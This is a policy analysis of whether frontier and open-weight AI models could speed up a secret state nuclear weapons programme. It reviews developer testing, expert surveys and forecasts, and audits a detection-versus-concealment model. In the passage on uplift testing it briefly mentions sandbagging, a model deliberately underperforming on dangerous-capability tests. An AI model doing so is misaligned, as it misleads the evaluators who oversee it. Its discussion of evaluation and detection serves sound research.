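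Open-weight models can also lag further behind in a particular dangerous skill than in general ability. The British and American government institutes that test AI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On another test, the best models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. Yet by Raschka's general measure it was only 95 days behind. The same could be true of skills useful in a weapons programme, but these institutes have published no such comparison for nuclear work.

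Raschka notes that developers may also have stronger models that they have not released. If so, the gap between open models and the real frontier is larger than any public index shows, but a state that wants help cannot use those models either.

A lag of four months, or even ten, makes little difference to a nuclear weapons programme that takes many years. The lag is more useful to people trying to prevent misuse, because when a hosted model gains a dangerous capability, governments and developers have a few months to study the problem before they should expect an open model to have it too.

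### States that can train their own models

Open weights matter much less to a state that can train a good model itself. Its scientists could use the model in private, choose the training data and leave out refusal training. Keeping other developers' weights secret would make the work more expensive but would not prevent it.

Training a leading model is too expensive for most countries, but a government does not necessarily need a leading one. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. A rich country of nine million people can therefore build a model without relying on an AI company. This does not show that the Swiss model matches the best commercial ones, or that a poor country under sanctions could do the same.

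The countries most able to train their own models overlap with the technologically advanced states that already understand the nuclear fuel cycle. If one of these states tried to build a bomb, the open release of models would affect the cost of its programme more than its access to an AI adviser.

Open weights make the biggest difference to a state with no AI industry. It could download a model for free that it could not build itself, and no foreign company could cut off its access. Running the largest models still takes a lot of computing equipment (Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters), but a government could buy enough to run one far more easily than it could build an enrichment plant. States with no AI industry are also the most likely to resemble Libya, which had equipment but few people who could use it. Open weights therefore give the most additional AI help to the states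 least able to use it to build a weapon.

Monitoring a hosted model stops a secret nuclear programme only if the company that runs the model, or its government, wants to stop it. A state whose powerful protector tolerates its nuclear ambitions, as Narang believes China did with North Korea, might be allowed to use the protector's hosted models, in which case keeping weights secret would do little to hinder it.

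### What open release is good for

Supporters of open release value the same lack of central control that makes it risky. Casper and colleagues list wider research and less concentrated power among the benefits of open release. Independent researchers can study an open model's weights directly, which they usually cannot do with a hosted one. After DeepSeek published its R1 model, for example, outside groups could do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* also produced a set of open models that other researchers can use to study filtering.

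Open models can serve people whom companies neglect. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Open models can also be cheaper. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the leading hosted one on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60 per cent as much.

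Moonshot argues that open models also improve security, because more organisations can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, including old programs that get little attention. Nuclear inspectors, who handle confidential footage, could benefit too.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. CFG cites a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national income worldwide in the long run, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for advanced open-weight models. Open-source software is also only loosely comparable to these models, because people can read and change its code, while nobody fully understands a model's weights.

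Many of these benefits do not require the most capable models. The cassava tool fits on a phone, and the Māori speech models do one specialised job. CFG therefore argues for deciding model by model and says developers should publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Openness and security conflict most for the few models near the frontier, which are also the ones safety researchers most want to examine.

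## What tests and experts say about present models, and how soon it could matter

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. They publish a good deal of what they learn about biology, chemistry and hacking, but very little about nuclear weapons. The public evidence on how much present models would help a nuclear weapons programme therefore consists of a few short test reports and expert opinions.

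### What an uplift test has to compare

Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other resources available. To measure it, researchers need to give two similar groups the same task and the same amount of time. One group gets the model, and the other gets only what people would otherwise use, such as search engines and textbooks. If 40 per cent of the first group succeed and 35 per cent of the second, the model has added five percentage points. Without the second group, researchers can tell only that the model provides relevant information, which people might also find in a library.

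The result depends heavily on what the second group may use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, as its baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Comparing a new model with either baseline measures everything that AI has added, while comparing it with the developer's previous model would usually show a smaller difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of people succeed without AI, and 24, 28 and 32 per cent succeed with three successive models. The third model's success rate is 12 points higher than the rate without AI, but only four points higher than the second model's.

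Both companies consider rival models when they decide how much protection to apply. Google treats a release as less risky if a similarly capable public model has weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protections, though it promises to stay more protective than that developer. One careless release, especially of open weights, could therefore lower standards at other companies.

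Testing Allison and Herzog's claim requires a different comparison, because a government already has scientists, engineers and perhaps foreign suppliers. OpenAI's main threshold for biological and chemical weapons is about novices with a basic technical background, and Google's is about "low to medium resourced actors". A model might save a government's specialists a year even if it is useless to such people, or it might teach a novice a great deal that those specialists already know. Researchers can test only small parts of the work, because nobody can run a trial in which two groups of engineers try to build an enrichment plant.

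Most tests are much cheaper than a trial with two groups. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relied on multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, in which experts play the part of an attacker. The red-teamers compared the model's answers with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide. That is better than no baseline, but a summary does not show how well real people would do with the internet alone.

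A good test also has to draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, and says it should also try further training if it plans to publish the weights, since users could do the same. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may achieve later. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on sandbagging in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

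### Why nuclear results are scarce

Testing a model requires experts who can mark its answers. A university virologist can do this for many questions about viruses, but most people who know whether an answer about weapon design is right work for governments, which forbid them to say. OpenAI gives this as a reason why nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar problem with the security of nuclear sites. Without realistic information about threats and weaknesses, a company struggles to work out how harm could occur, design a test for it, and decide what score should raise concern.

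A company cannot easily get around this by writing its own answer key, because US law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government files.

Testers with a security clearance can grade a model's answers but often cannot explain the grades, because telling a developer exactly which answers were correct would confirm secrets. Publishing the grades would be worse, because an inexperienced weapons team has trouble telling good advice from bad, and a public list of what a model gets right would partly solve that problem.

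The secrecy is therefore reasonable, but when a developer says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its model did badly or alarmingly well.

### What the developers disclose

OpenAI's early findings are dated, because present models are far more capable than the ones it tested. In the system card for GPT-4, the safety report that accompanied the model in March 2023, the company wrote that access to the model was not enough by itself for someone to obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Its testers completed some research faster than with a search engine, sometimes by several hours. For o1, a model from late 2024, OpenAI had nine radiological and nuclear specialists, screened for experience in government and industry, question a version that had not been trained to refuse requests.

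In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks it tracks most closely to a new research category. To be on the main list, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI did not say which condition nuclear weapons failed to meet, though they are obviously severe. The company mentioned classified knowledge and the difficulty of getting material and equipment, so measurability was probably the main problem.

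OpenAI defined the nuclear ability that worried it as one that could create a nuclear threat, or greatly speed up work on one, "while remaining undetected". This definition is close to Allison and Herzog's concern and, unlike the biological threshold, would cover a state as well as a novice. But OpenAI has not published a way to measure the ability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers nuclear attacks. The upper two of its three CBRN tiers, however, describe only biological and chemical threats, so no nuclear result would clearly move a model to a higher tier. Thirteen months after making nuclear weapons a research topic, OpenAI said it was still developing its nuclear threat models.

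Anthropic has relied on the NNSA, its partner on the nuclear classifier, to test its models for nuclear risk. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it ran no tests of nuclear risk itself, that the NNSA shared only general results and guidance with it, and that it did not publish them. People who know the subject therefore do the testing, but the public learns almost nothing about the results. In June 2026, Anthropic gave biology and cybersecurity as its examples of high-risk fields in which Claude Fable 5 had extra protections.

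Google has published more than the others. Its red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers were "generally accurate and actionable" but added little to what was already on the web. In biology, chemistry and radiological weapons, the answers mostly saved time and lacked practical detail. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels, and judged its answers too incomplete to help significantly. Google did not say who these testers were or what they asked.

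The red-teamers found the information "accurate and actionable", the opposite of their finding in the other three fields, but it was already public. The Nth Country Experiment showed in the 1960s how far three good physicists could get with public information. The finding is more worrying in the case of a state with few such physicists, which might not have been able to find and understand the same material alone. Comparing the model's output with the web does not measure how much that state would gain.

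Google's 2026 framework has no separate nuclear level either. All four kinds of weapon share one threshold for severe harm. They also share a lower one, which Google added in April, for attacks that would be significant but less than severe. A report that a model has not reached a shared threshold therefore gives little idea of how close it came on nuclear questions.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for nuclear weapons. The omission is notable because Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, and a developer has to find problems before releasing weights because it can't recall them afterward.

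### The fuller evidence on biology and chemistry

OpenAI handles biological and chemical risks very differently from nuclear ones. In 2025 it decided to treat GPT-5's main reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give meaningful help to a novice. It says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold only because it could not rule this out. OpenAI has therefore responded to uncertainty about biology with extra protections, but to uncertainty about nuclear weapons with more research. The company can defend this difference on the grounds that a terrorist who gets good advice on nuclear weapons still has no fissile material, though this defence is weaker for a state that can make its own.

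Biologists have also produced better tests. Google runs its models on outside benchmarks that other developers can use, so readers can compare scores. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on one set of laboratory questions, but no better on another set about troubleshooting work with viruses.

The most useful method is a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran one in which some novices had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. Google considered the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, but did not report the figures. Such a trial tests whether a model can teach people manual skills, which is the main uncertainty about tacit knowledge in nuclear programmes. A similar trial in ordinary precision engineering would require no secrets, and it would reveal more about Allison and Herzog's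 claim than another exam.

Google's outside testers found that, in chemistry and biology, Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training. It had little value for people with less training and sometimes made them do worse. If nuclear work follows the same pattern, a state with a competent nuclear industry would gain more than a state without one.

In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* listed cyber, biological and chemical terrorism as dangers that developers and government testing institutes now consider credible. It did not list nuclear terrorism, probably because nuclear material is so hard for terrorists to get. The omission therefore gives little reassurance about governments seeking nuclear weapons.

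### A year of asking experts

With so few test results, much depends on expert judgement. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year-long study of how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. Natasha Bajema works at the Middlebury Institute, as Herzog does, and Mara Zarka works at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, paid for the study.

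Bajema and Zarka began with a literature review and interviews, then surveyed specialists with about 150 questions on each stage of a weapons programme, from research to delivery. People from government, universities and industry then discussed the answers at a workshop and used forecasting techniques to explore what might happen next. Bajema and Zarka preferred people who advise or support governments, because they considered much of the existing literature speculative and had few real cases to study.

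Between 20 and 42 people, mostly from the United States and allied countries, answered each of the main nuclear questions. They could skip questions outside their field, which probably improved the answers but means that the respondents varied from question to question.

Most respondents agreed that specialised AI trained to make predictions could help with weapon design if it had good data. They expected generative AI, which includes language models, to contribute modestly. They thought AI might bring small gains in manufacturing and could perhaps help with enrichment, although a lack of data and the complexity of the process would limit it.

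The published appendix describes these ratings in words, without percentages. If 20 people answered a question, "most" could mean 11 of them or 19. The ratings roughly show what a group of informed people believed, but they are too vague to measure how strongly the group agreed or to compare with a later survey.

Bajema and Zarka describe AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser" across all three kinds of weapon. On nuclear weapons, they find that AI may make an existing programme more efficient but does not make a weapon attainable for a country that lacks the basic requirements. They conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme, because it cannot produce fissile material or replace practical experience.

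They also question whether a weapons programme would bother with AI. Governments solved many of the technical problems decades ago, and the experts said that most non-state groups and many governments stick to methods they already trust. AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same team. Many of the experts also thought that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. That last argument applies well to a small group of amateurs but is less convincing for a government, which can give the answers to people with workshops, money and time to try again after failures.

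Bajema and Zarka say in their main text that states with strong expertise and resources have the most to gain from AI. They are less certain in the appendix, where they write that AI might have more effect on countries new to nuclear weapons than on established nuclear powers. They add that AI combined with 3D printing and robotics could help to overcome gaps in tacit knowledge, shorten timelines and avoid detection, which is close to Allison and Herzog's conjecture. The main text and the appendix are compatible if the biggest beneficiary is an industrial country that has never built a bomb, and the ten or so advanced treaty members in Allison and Herzog's model fit that description.

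The study supports the Frontier Model Forum's view that material is the main obstacle, but the two are not fully independent because the same Vienna centre took part in both. Neither included an experiment. The history of slow and failed enrichment programmes is stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

The survey is also getting old. The centre published Bajema and Zarka's paper in January 2026, but the paper is dated September 2025, so the experts answered before then. They were judging models that made up facts fairly often and had no record of solving major research problems.

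### Progress since the "few years" warning

Allison and Herzog submitted their article in July 2025, so "a few years" would mean roughly 2028. They did not name a date, and they used several rates of growth in their numerical model. AI has since improved fast enough that their timing looks reasonable for the intellectual part of the work.

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A month later the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), it had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made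 progress on about 9 per cent of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

AI has also improved at ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that people can do at a computer and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

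Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will reach expert level and beyond. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its forecasters think AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

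The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Both groups answered in April and May, before that autumn's mathematical results, which might have changed some minds.

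These forecasts are about different milestones, so averaging them would make little sense. A weapons programme could also benefit before AI can do every job, because a system that is excellent at physics and programming could help even if it were poor at law or journalism. The later forecasts are therefore compatible with AI giving weapon designers useful help this decade.

### What faster AI would speed up

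AI has advanced most quickly where a computer can check the answer. A program can verify a formal proof, and automated tests can check new software, so thousands of agents can try different ideas and keep the ones that pass. Some of the work in a weapons programme can be checked this way, because finding errors in code and choosing efficient methods of calculation are ordinary computing problems. Progress in mathematics and programming should apply to this work almost directly.

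It carries over much less to predicting how a real device would behave. The Navier–Stokes result is about what a set of equations allows, and even a perfect proof cannot replace the test data that a new nuclear state lacks.

Planning lies somewhere between the two. AI can give useful advice on it, but nobody can quickly check a ten-year plan, so developers cannot improve AI's planning by the rapid trial and error that works for proofs.

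How much AI shortens a weapons programme depends on how much of the programme's time goes into problems that AI can solve. If AI made technical problem-solving ten times as fast, an imaginary ten-year programme would shrink to 8.2 years if that work accounted for two of the ten years, and to 4.6 if it accounted for six. The historical record does not give a reliable figure for this share, which surely varies from country to country. Making the AI even faster would hardly shorten the programme further, because nearly all the remaining time goes into building, production, waiting for supplies and politics.

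Even if Allison and Herzog are right about when the tools will arrive, a new nuclear state might not follow soon afterwards. Suppose that hosted models can replace a weapons team's specialists in 2028, and that open models catch up by the start of 2029. A government that began a programme then and matched the seven-year average of the early nuclear states would have a weapon in 2036. If AI halved the time, it would have one in 2032. Most later programmes were much slower or failed. Other governments would also have those years to notice the programme.

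Robots could change this calculation more than better language models could. Bajema and Zarka think AI could get better at hands-on work as it is combined with robotics, including humanoid machines. Robots that could install equipment, recognise faults and keep a plant running would weaken the argument about skilled staff. The plant would still need uranium and a factory to make its equipment.

### Have events overtaken the experts?

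Some of the 2025 judgements are already out of date. Allison and Herzog described models as often narrow and less reliable than human researchers, which is no longer true in much of mathematics. Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro fairly measured that model in November 2025 but are a poor guide to what Gemini 4 can do. OpenAI's risk assessments show how quickly such results can become outdated. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model, largely because of tests from the previous few days. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra the following month and confirmed that it was the company's first model to reach that level.

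Bajema and Zarka said they would reconsider if, for example, AI mastered the basic laws of science, or matched human knowledge in every field and began to advance science by itself. AI already produces important new results in mathematics, but it has not shown the same independence in experimental physics or engineering, which are closer to what a weapons programme needs. So one of their warning signs has partly appeared, about a year into a study period of five to ten years.

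Their argument about data has also become weaker. They stressed that a model is only as good as its training data, and that good data on nuclear weapons are scarce or secret. Yet AI has solved mathematical problems whose answers were not in any data set, by reasoning from what it had already learned. A model might similarly work out some scientific knowledge that nobody has published. But it cannot work out the result of a measurement that depends on an unknown property of a material, so the scarcity of test data is as serious an obstacle as before.

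The judgement that AI cannot supply fissile material still holds. Progress in mathematics, such as a proof in topology, did not make uranium, factories or export licences any easier to get in December 2026, and no developer has shown that a model can replace an experienced enrichment workforce. "Efficiency, Not Accessibility" is still a sensible description of what AI offers a state starting from nothing, although the gain in efficiency could now be much larger than the experts expected.

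The description fits least well for a government that already has highly enriched uranium, as Iran did when inspectors last checked. Better AI could save such a state time on weaponisation, and even a few months could matter to other governments estimating how long they have to respond.

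## A model of the race between concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog's Relative Advantage Index quantifies the race between concealment and detection. They built a model around it to estimate how many secret attempts to build a bomb would escape detection in ten years. Most of the inputs are judgements, not measurements, but writing them as formulas makes clear what has to be true for AI to matter, and anyone can check the results with a spreadsheet.

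### The two scores

At any time t, counted in years from 2025, the index is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The index is the proliferator's capability score, P, minus the detector's, D. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. A negative index means the detectors are ahead. The points have no physical meaning. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a consensus that detectors have a meaningful lead, and they say only the gap and its rate of change matter.

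P grows along a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises almost exponentially at first and levels off as it nears a ceiling:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The parameter g sets the speed of growth, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The ceiling of 120 represents limits that no design tool can remove, such as the supply of material.

D rises in steps, as detection has after past crises. In the standard case it gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7, then stays at 59. The paper compares these steps to the arrival of environmental sampling and of routine high-resolution satellite images.

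### From a gap to undetected attempts

The gap between the scores determines the chance that outsiders detect an attempt:

Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(κ × RAI))

The parameter κ (kappa) sets how sharply the chance of detection falls as the proliferator catches up, and its standard value is 0.4. The chance is close to 100 per cent when the detectors are far ahead, 55 per cent when the scores are equal, and falls towards 10 per cent when the proliferator is far ahead. Allison and Herzog set this floor because they think monitoring always has some chance of uncovering a secret programme.

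They also assume 0.05 attempts a year across the whole world, or one every 20 years. Multiplying that rate by the chance of missing an attempt, and adding up the result over the decade, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ 0.05 × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt

If R(10) is 0.40, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33 per cent. Allison and Herzog first call R a probability, which cannot be right because one of their results is 1.44, but they later correctly define it as an expected number.

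In some runs they add what they call opportunism: more governments try for a bomb when they see that detection has fallen behind. The yearly rate of attempts becomes

λ(t) = 0.05 × [1 + 3σ(0.1 × (RAI(t) − 40))]

where σ is another S-curve, running from 0 to 1. The rate stays close to 0.05 while the detectors lead and climbs towards 0.20 as the proliferator's lead passes 40 points. The fourfold increase represents two or three extra countries that secretly decide to go ahead.

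### Three speeds of AI and one big push on detection

Allison and Herzog run the model with three rates of technological growth. In "Limited AI", language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and proliferation-enabling technology doubles every 36 months (g = 0.23). In "Disruptive AI", it doubles every 25 months (g = 0.33). In "Transformative AI", where AI systems help improve their successors, it doubles every seven months (g = 1.19).

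Further runs repeat each speed with a "moonshot", a large, early investment in detection. D then gains 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, reaching 82. Better combination of sensor data also raises κ to 0.6. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| Scenario | Standard detection | Moonshot | Standard, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
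|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection can contain the risk if AI improves moderately, but not if it improves very fast. In the fastest case with opportunism, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 76 per cent, and the moonshot lowers it only to 59 per cent. If AI improves that fast, they argue, slowing the spread of the technology or reducing governments' desire for the bomb would achieve more than better detectors.

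### The slow case step by step

In the limited case P climbs from 20 to about 34 by year 3, when D rises from 50 to 55. To find when P catches up, set it equal to 55:

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

This rearranges to e^(−0.23t) = 0.236, which gives t = 6.27 years. In year 7 the second upgrade brings the detectors to 59, but P has just reached 60, so they are still one point behind. By year 10 the proliferator is 21 points ahead.

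In the first six years, nearly every attempt is detected. After the crossing, the probability of detection soon falls towards its minimum, and outsiders miss about nine attempts in ten. Over the whole decade, the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.17, which gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one.

With the moonshot, D reaches 82 by year 6, while P is only at 80 in year 10. The detectors therefore stay ahead for the whole decade, and the total falls by about 98 per cent, to 0.003.

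### Counting the years after the crossing

These totals depend almost entirely on when the two curves cross. The detection curve is so steep that almost every attempt is caught before the crossing and 90 per cent are missed after it. At a rate of 0.05 attempts a year, that makes 0.045 undetected attempts a year after the crossing. So without opportunism, R(10) is very nearly 0.045 times the number of years left in the decade when the curves cross.

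| Scenario | Crossing (year) | 0.045 × years left | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.27 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.37 | 0.253 | 0.261 |
| Transformative AI | 1.07 | 0.402 | 0.403 |
| Limited AI, moonshot | 10.34 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI, moonshot | 7.21 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| Transformative AI, moonshot | 1.41 | 0.387 | 0.388 |

This explains why the moonshot does so little against the fastest AI. It delays the crossing by about four months, from year 1.07 to year 1.41, because P quickly passes 62. The upgrades in years 3 and 6 arrive too late to restore the lead. At the middle speed, the third upgrade arrives just in time in year 6, when P is at 71 and D at 72, and delays the crossing by about another year.

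The moonshot's near-total success in the limited case depends heavily on the ten-year period. Allison and Herzog's formula puts the crossing time under the moonshot at year 10.34, four months after the period ends, although they write that it goes to infinity. If the period were 15 years and neither side got further upgrades, the standard case would produce about 0.39 undetected attempts and the moonshot case about 0.21, so the moonshot would prevent fewer than half. Detectors would presumably keep improving after year 6. But they gave P a ceiling of 120 and D a highest value of 82, so in all six scenarios the proliferator eventually wins, and investment in detection can only delay that.

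If governments are opportunistic, the fast case changes, because the size of the proliferator's lead then matters as well as when it begins. The moonshot still delays the crossing by only four months, but it shrinks the eventual lead from about 61 points to 38, which tempts fewer governments. Nearly all of the fall from 1.44 to 0.90 comes from attempts that never start. Deterrence is therefore a better argument for the moonshot than detection, but it requires governments to know roughly how far behind the detectors are, which intelligence services try hard to keep secret.

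### Slips in the article

Several statements in the article do not match its formulas, though the six results without opportunism are sound.

The first detection formula that Allison and Herzog print has a sign error. As written, it makes detection almost impossible in 2025 and almost certain once the proliferator is far ahead. A later version, given above, corrects the sign, and the published results match it. An appendix repeats the error, though the description beside it fits the correct sign. Allison and Herzog used OpenAI's o3 model to check their derivations and reviewed its output themselves.

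A more important slip is the paper's claim that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. Undetected attempts are proportional to one minus the floor, so the change lowers the miss rate from 90 to 85 per cent and cuts the risk by less than 6 per cent. Halving the risk would require a floor of 55 per cent. The appendix gives a more plausible figure, with the risk rising by about a quarter when the floor drops from 25 to 5 per cent.

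They nevertheless rank the floor as one of the two most powerful influences on the results, along with the strength of opportunism. They rank the ceiling on P and the opportunism threshold among the minor influences, although they report that each shifts the risk by about 40 per cent. They also say that increasing the strength of opportunism from 1 to 5 more than doubles the risk at all three speeds of AI, but their table shows no effect at the slowest speed.

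The opportunism results are also hard to reproduce. In the printed formula, the rate of attempts doubles when the proliferator is about 33 points ahead, not 45 as stated in the text. Summed over the decade, that formula gives about 1.34 undetected attempts for transformative AI and about 0.42 for disruptive AI, compared with the published 1.44 and 0.36. A steeper opportunism curve would fit both published figures better, so the simulation may have used a different setting from the printed one.

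Finally, the article's conclusion rests partly on a table of "elasticities", which should measure how much the risk changes when the index moves by one point. The table gives only each scenario's percentage difference from the disruptive case, so it adds no information about how sensitive the risk is to better detection.

None of this changes the ranking of the scenarios, but a government deciding what to fund should not rely on the article's claim that raising the floor slightly is one of the best uses of money.

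### How good is detection now?

Allison and Herzog say they chose κ to match a 90 per cent chance of detection, the IAEA's standard. But when the detectors are 30 points ahead, their formula gives a 99.9994 per cent chance, which means outsiders would miss only about one secret programme in 180,000.

Flattening the curve until detection starts at 90 per cent barely changes the limited case without the moonshot, where undetected attempts rise from 0.17 to about 0.18. With the moonshot, however, about 0.05 attempts would escape detection instead of 0.003, even if the investment still made the curve 50 per cent steeper. The moonshot would then prevent about 70 per cent of undetected attempts, which is still impressive but well below 98 per cent.

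The 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to finding secret plants. Allison and Herzog took it from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, where 90 per cent is the "high" setting and 20 per cent the "low" one. Inspectors choose the setting before they start work, to plan how much declared material to sample. The figure applies to detecting material missing from a known site, so it cannot show how often anyone would find an undeclared enrichment plant.

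Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, considered borrowing the figure in the same way. They proposed it as the simplest of four ways to estimate the chance of missing a secret facility, but warned that the result is practically impossible to validate. Another was to count past successes and failures, though they note that there are few historical cases.

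The agency's conclusions are much more cautious than either percentage. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It had not finished checking most of the others for undeclared material. This does not mean that it suspected them, and national intelligence services may know more. But near-certain detection is hard to reconcile with the fact that inspectors cannot yet give that assurance for many of the countries that grant them the widest access.

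Detection can also get worse, as it has in Iran since June 2025. Detection never gets worse in the model, and adjusting the speed of AI would not capture the effects of war or refused access.

### How often do states try?

Every result is proportional to the assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year, so if the true rate is half that, all the totals without opportunism halve. Allison and Herzog give three defences of the rate. One is that it reproduces the IAEA's 90 per cent chance of detection, but the number of attempts doesn't affect the share that outsiders catch. In another, they multiply the ten or so advanced treaty members by a 0.5 per cent yearly chance that each will start a secret programme, a figure they call modest but give no source for.

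Allison and Herzog's remaining defence is historical. They count four secret efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, which gives roughly 0.11 a year. They then leave out Iraq and North Korea because those programmes began before 1991, which lowers the rate to 0.06. By the same rule they should leave out Iran, whose secret enrichment work inspectors traced back to the mid-1980s. That would leave only Syria and a rate of 0.03. They also omit Libya, although they mention its exposure elsewhere. Adding it to the original four would give 0.15.

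So the same history supports annual rates from 0.03 to 0.15, depending on which programmes count. Chance widens the range further, since two events in 34 years are statistically compatible with a true rate between about 0.007 and 0.21.

A count of discoveries also leaves out any programmes that nobody found. There are few of these if detection was almost perfect, but otherwise the true rate is higher than the count suggests and the detectors' starting lead is too large. The historical record is not enough to determine both the rate and the lead.

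The model also treats an attempt as a single event that is either detected or not. A real programme lasts for years, and outsiders get a new chance to find it each year. If the 10 per cent floor were a yearly chance, a seven-year programme would have a 52 per cent chance of discovery even with detection far behind concealment. The model also gives attempts no other way to fail, although most programmes since 1970 have failed or stalled. Allison and Herzog sometimes call undetected attempts "successful", but escaping detection would not have made Libya's programme a success, since it still had equipment in unopened crates.

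### Does hiding improve as fast as AI?

The value of g matters more than anything else in the model because it determines the date of the crossing. The parameter is supposed to measure how quickly states get better at building a bomb in secret, but Allison and Herzog take its value from the pace of general technology.

The slow rate matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery, though satellite images mainly help detection. The middle rate combines Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, with the 25 months between the releases of GPT-4 and o3. Those 25 months are a doubling time only if o3 is twice as good as GPT-4 by some measure, and none is given.

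They cite "Ray's Law" for the fast rate. It comes from *Monday's Musings* (2025), a blog post by Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm. The post states that AI capabilities double every seven months and that this means a 1,500 per cent increase in two years, but doubling at that rate would give about 980 per cent. The seven-month figure probably comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to METR (2026), data it released in March 2025, a month before the blog post, showed one measure of AI doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

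METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. METR expects the horizon to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

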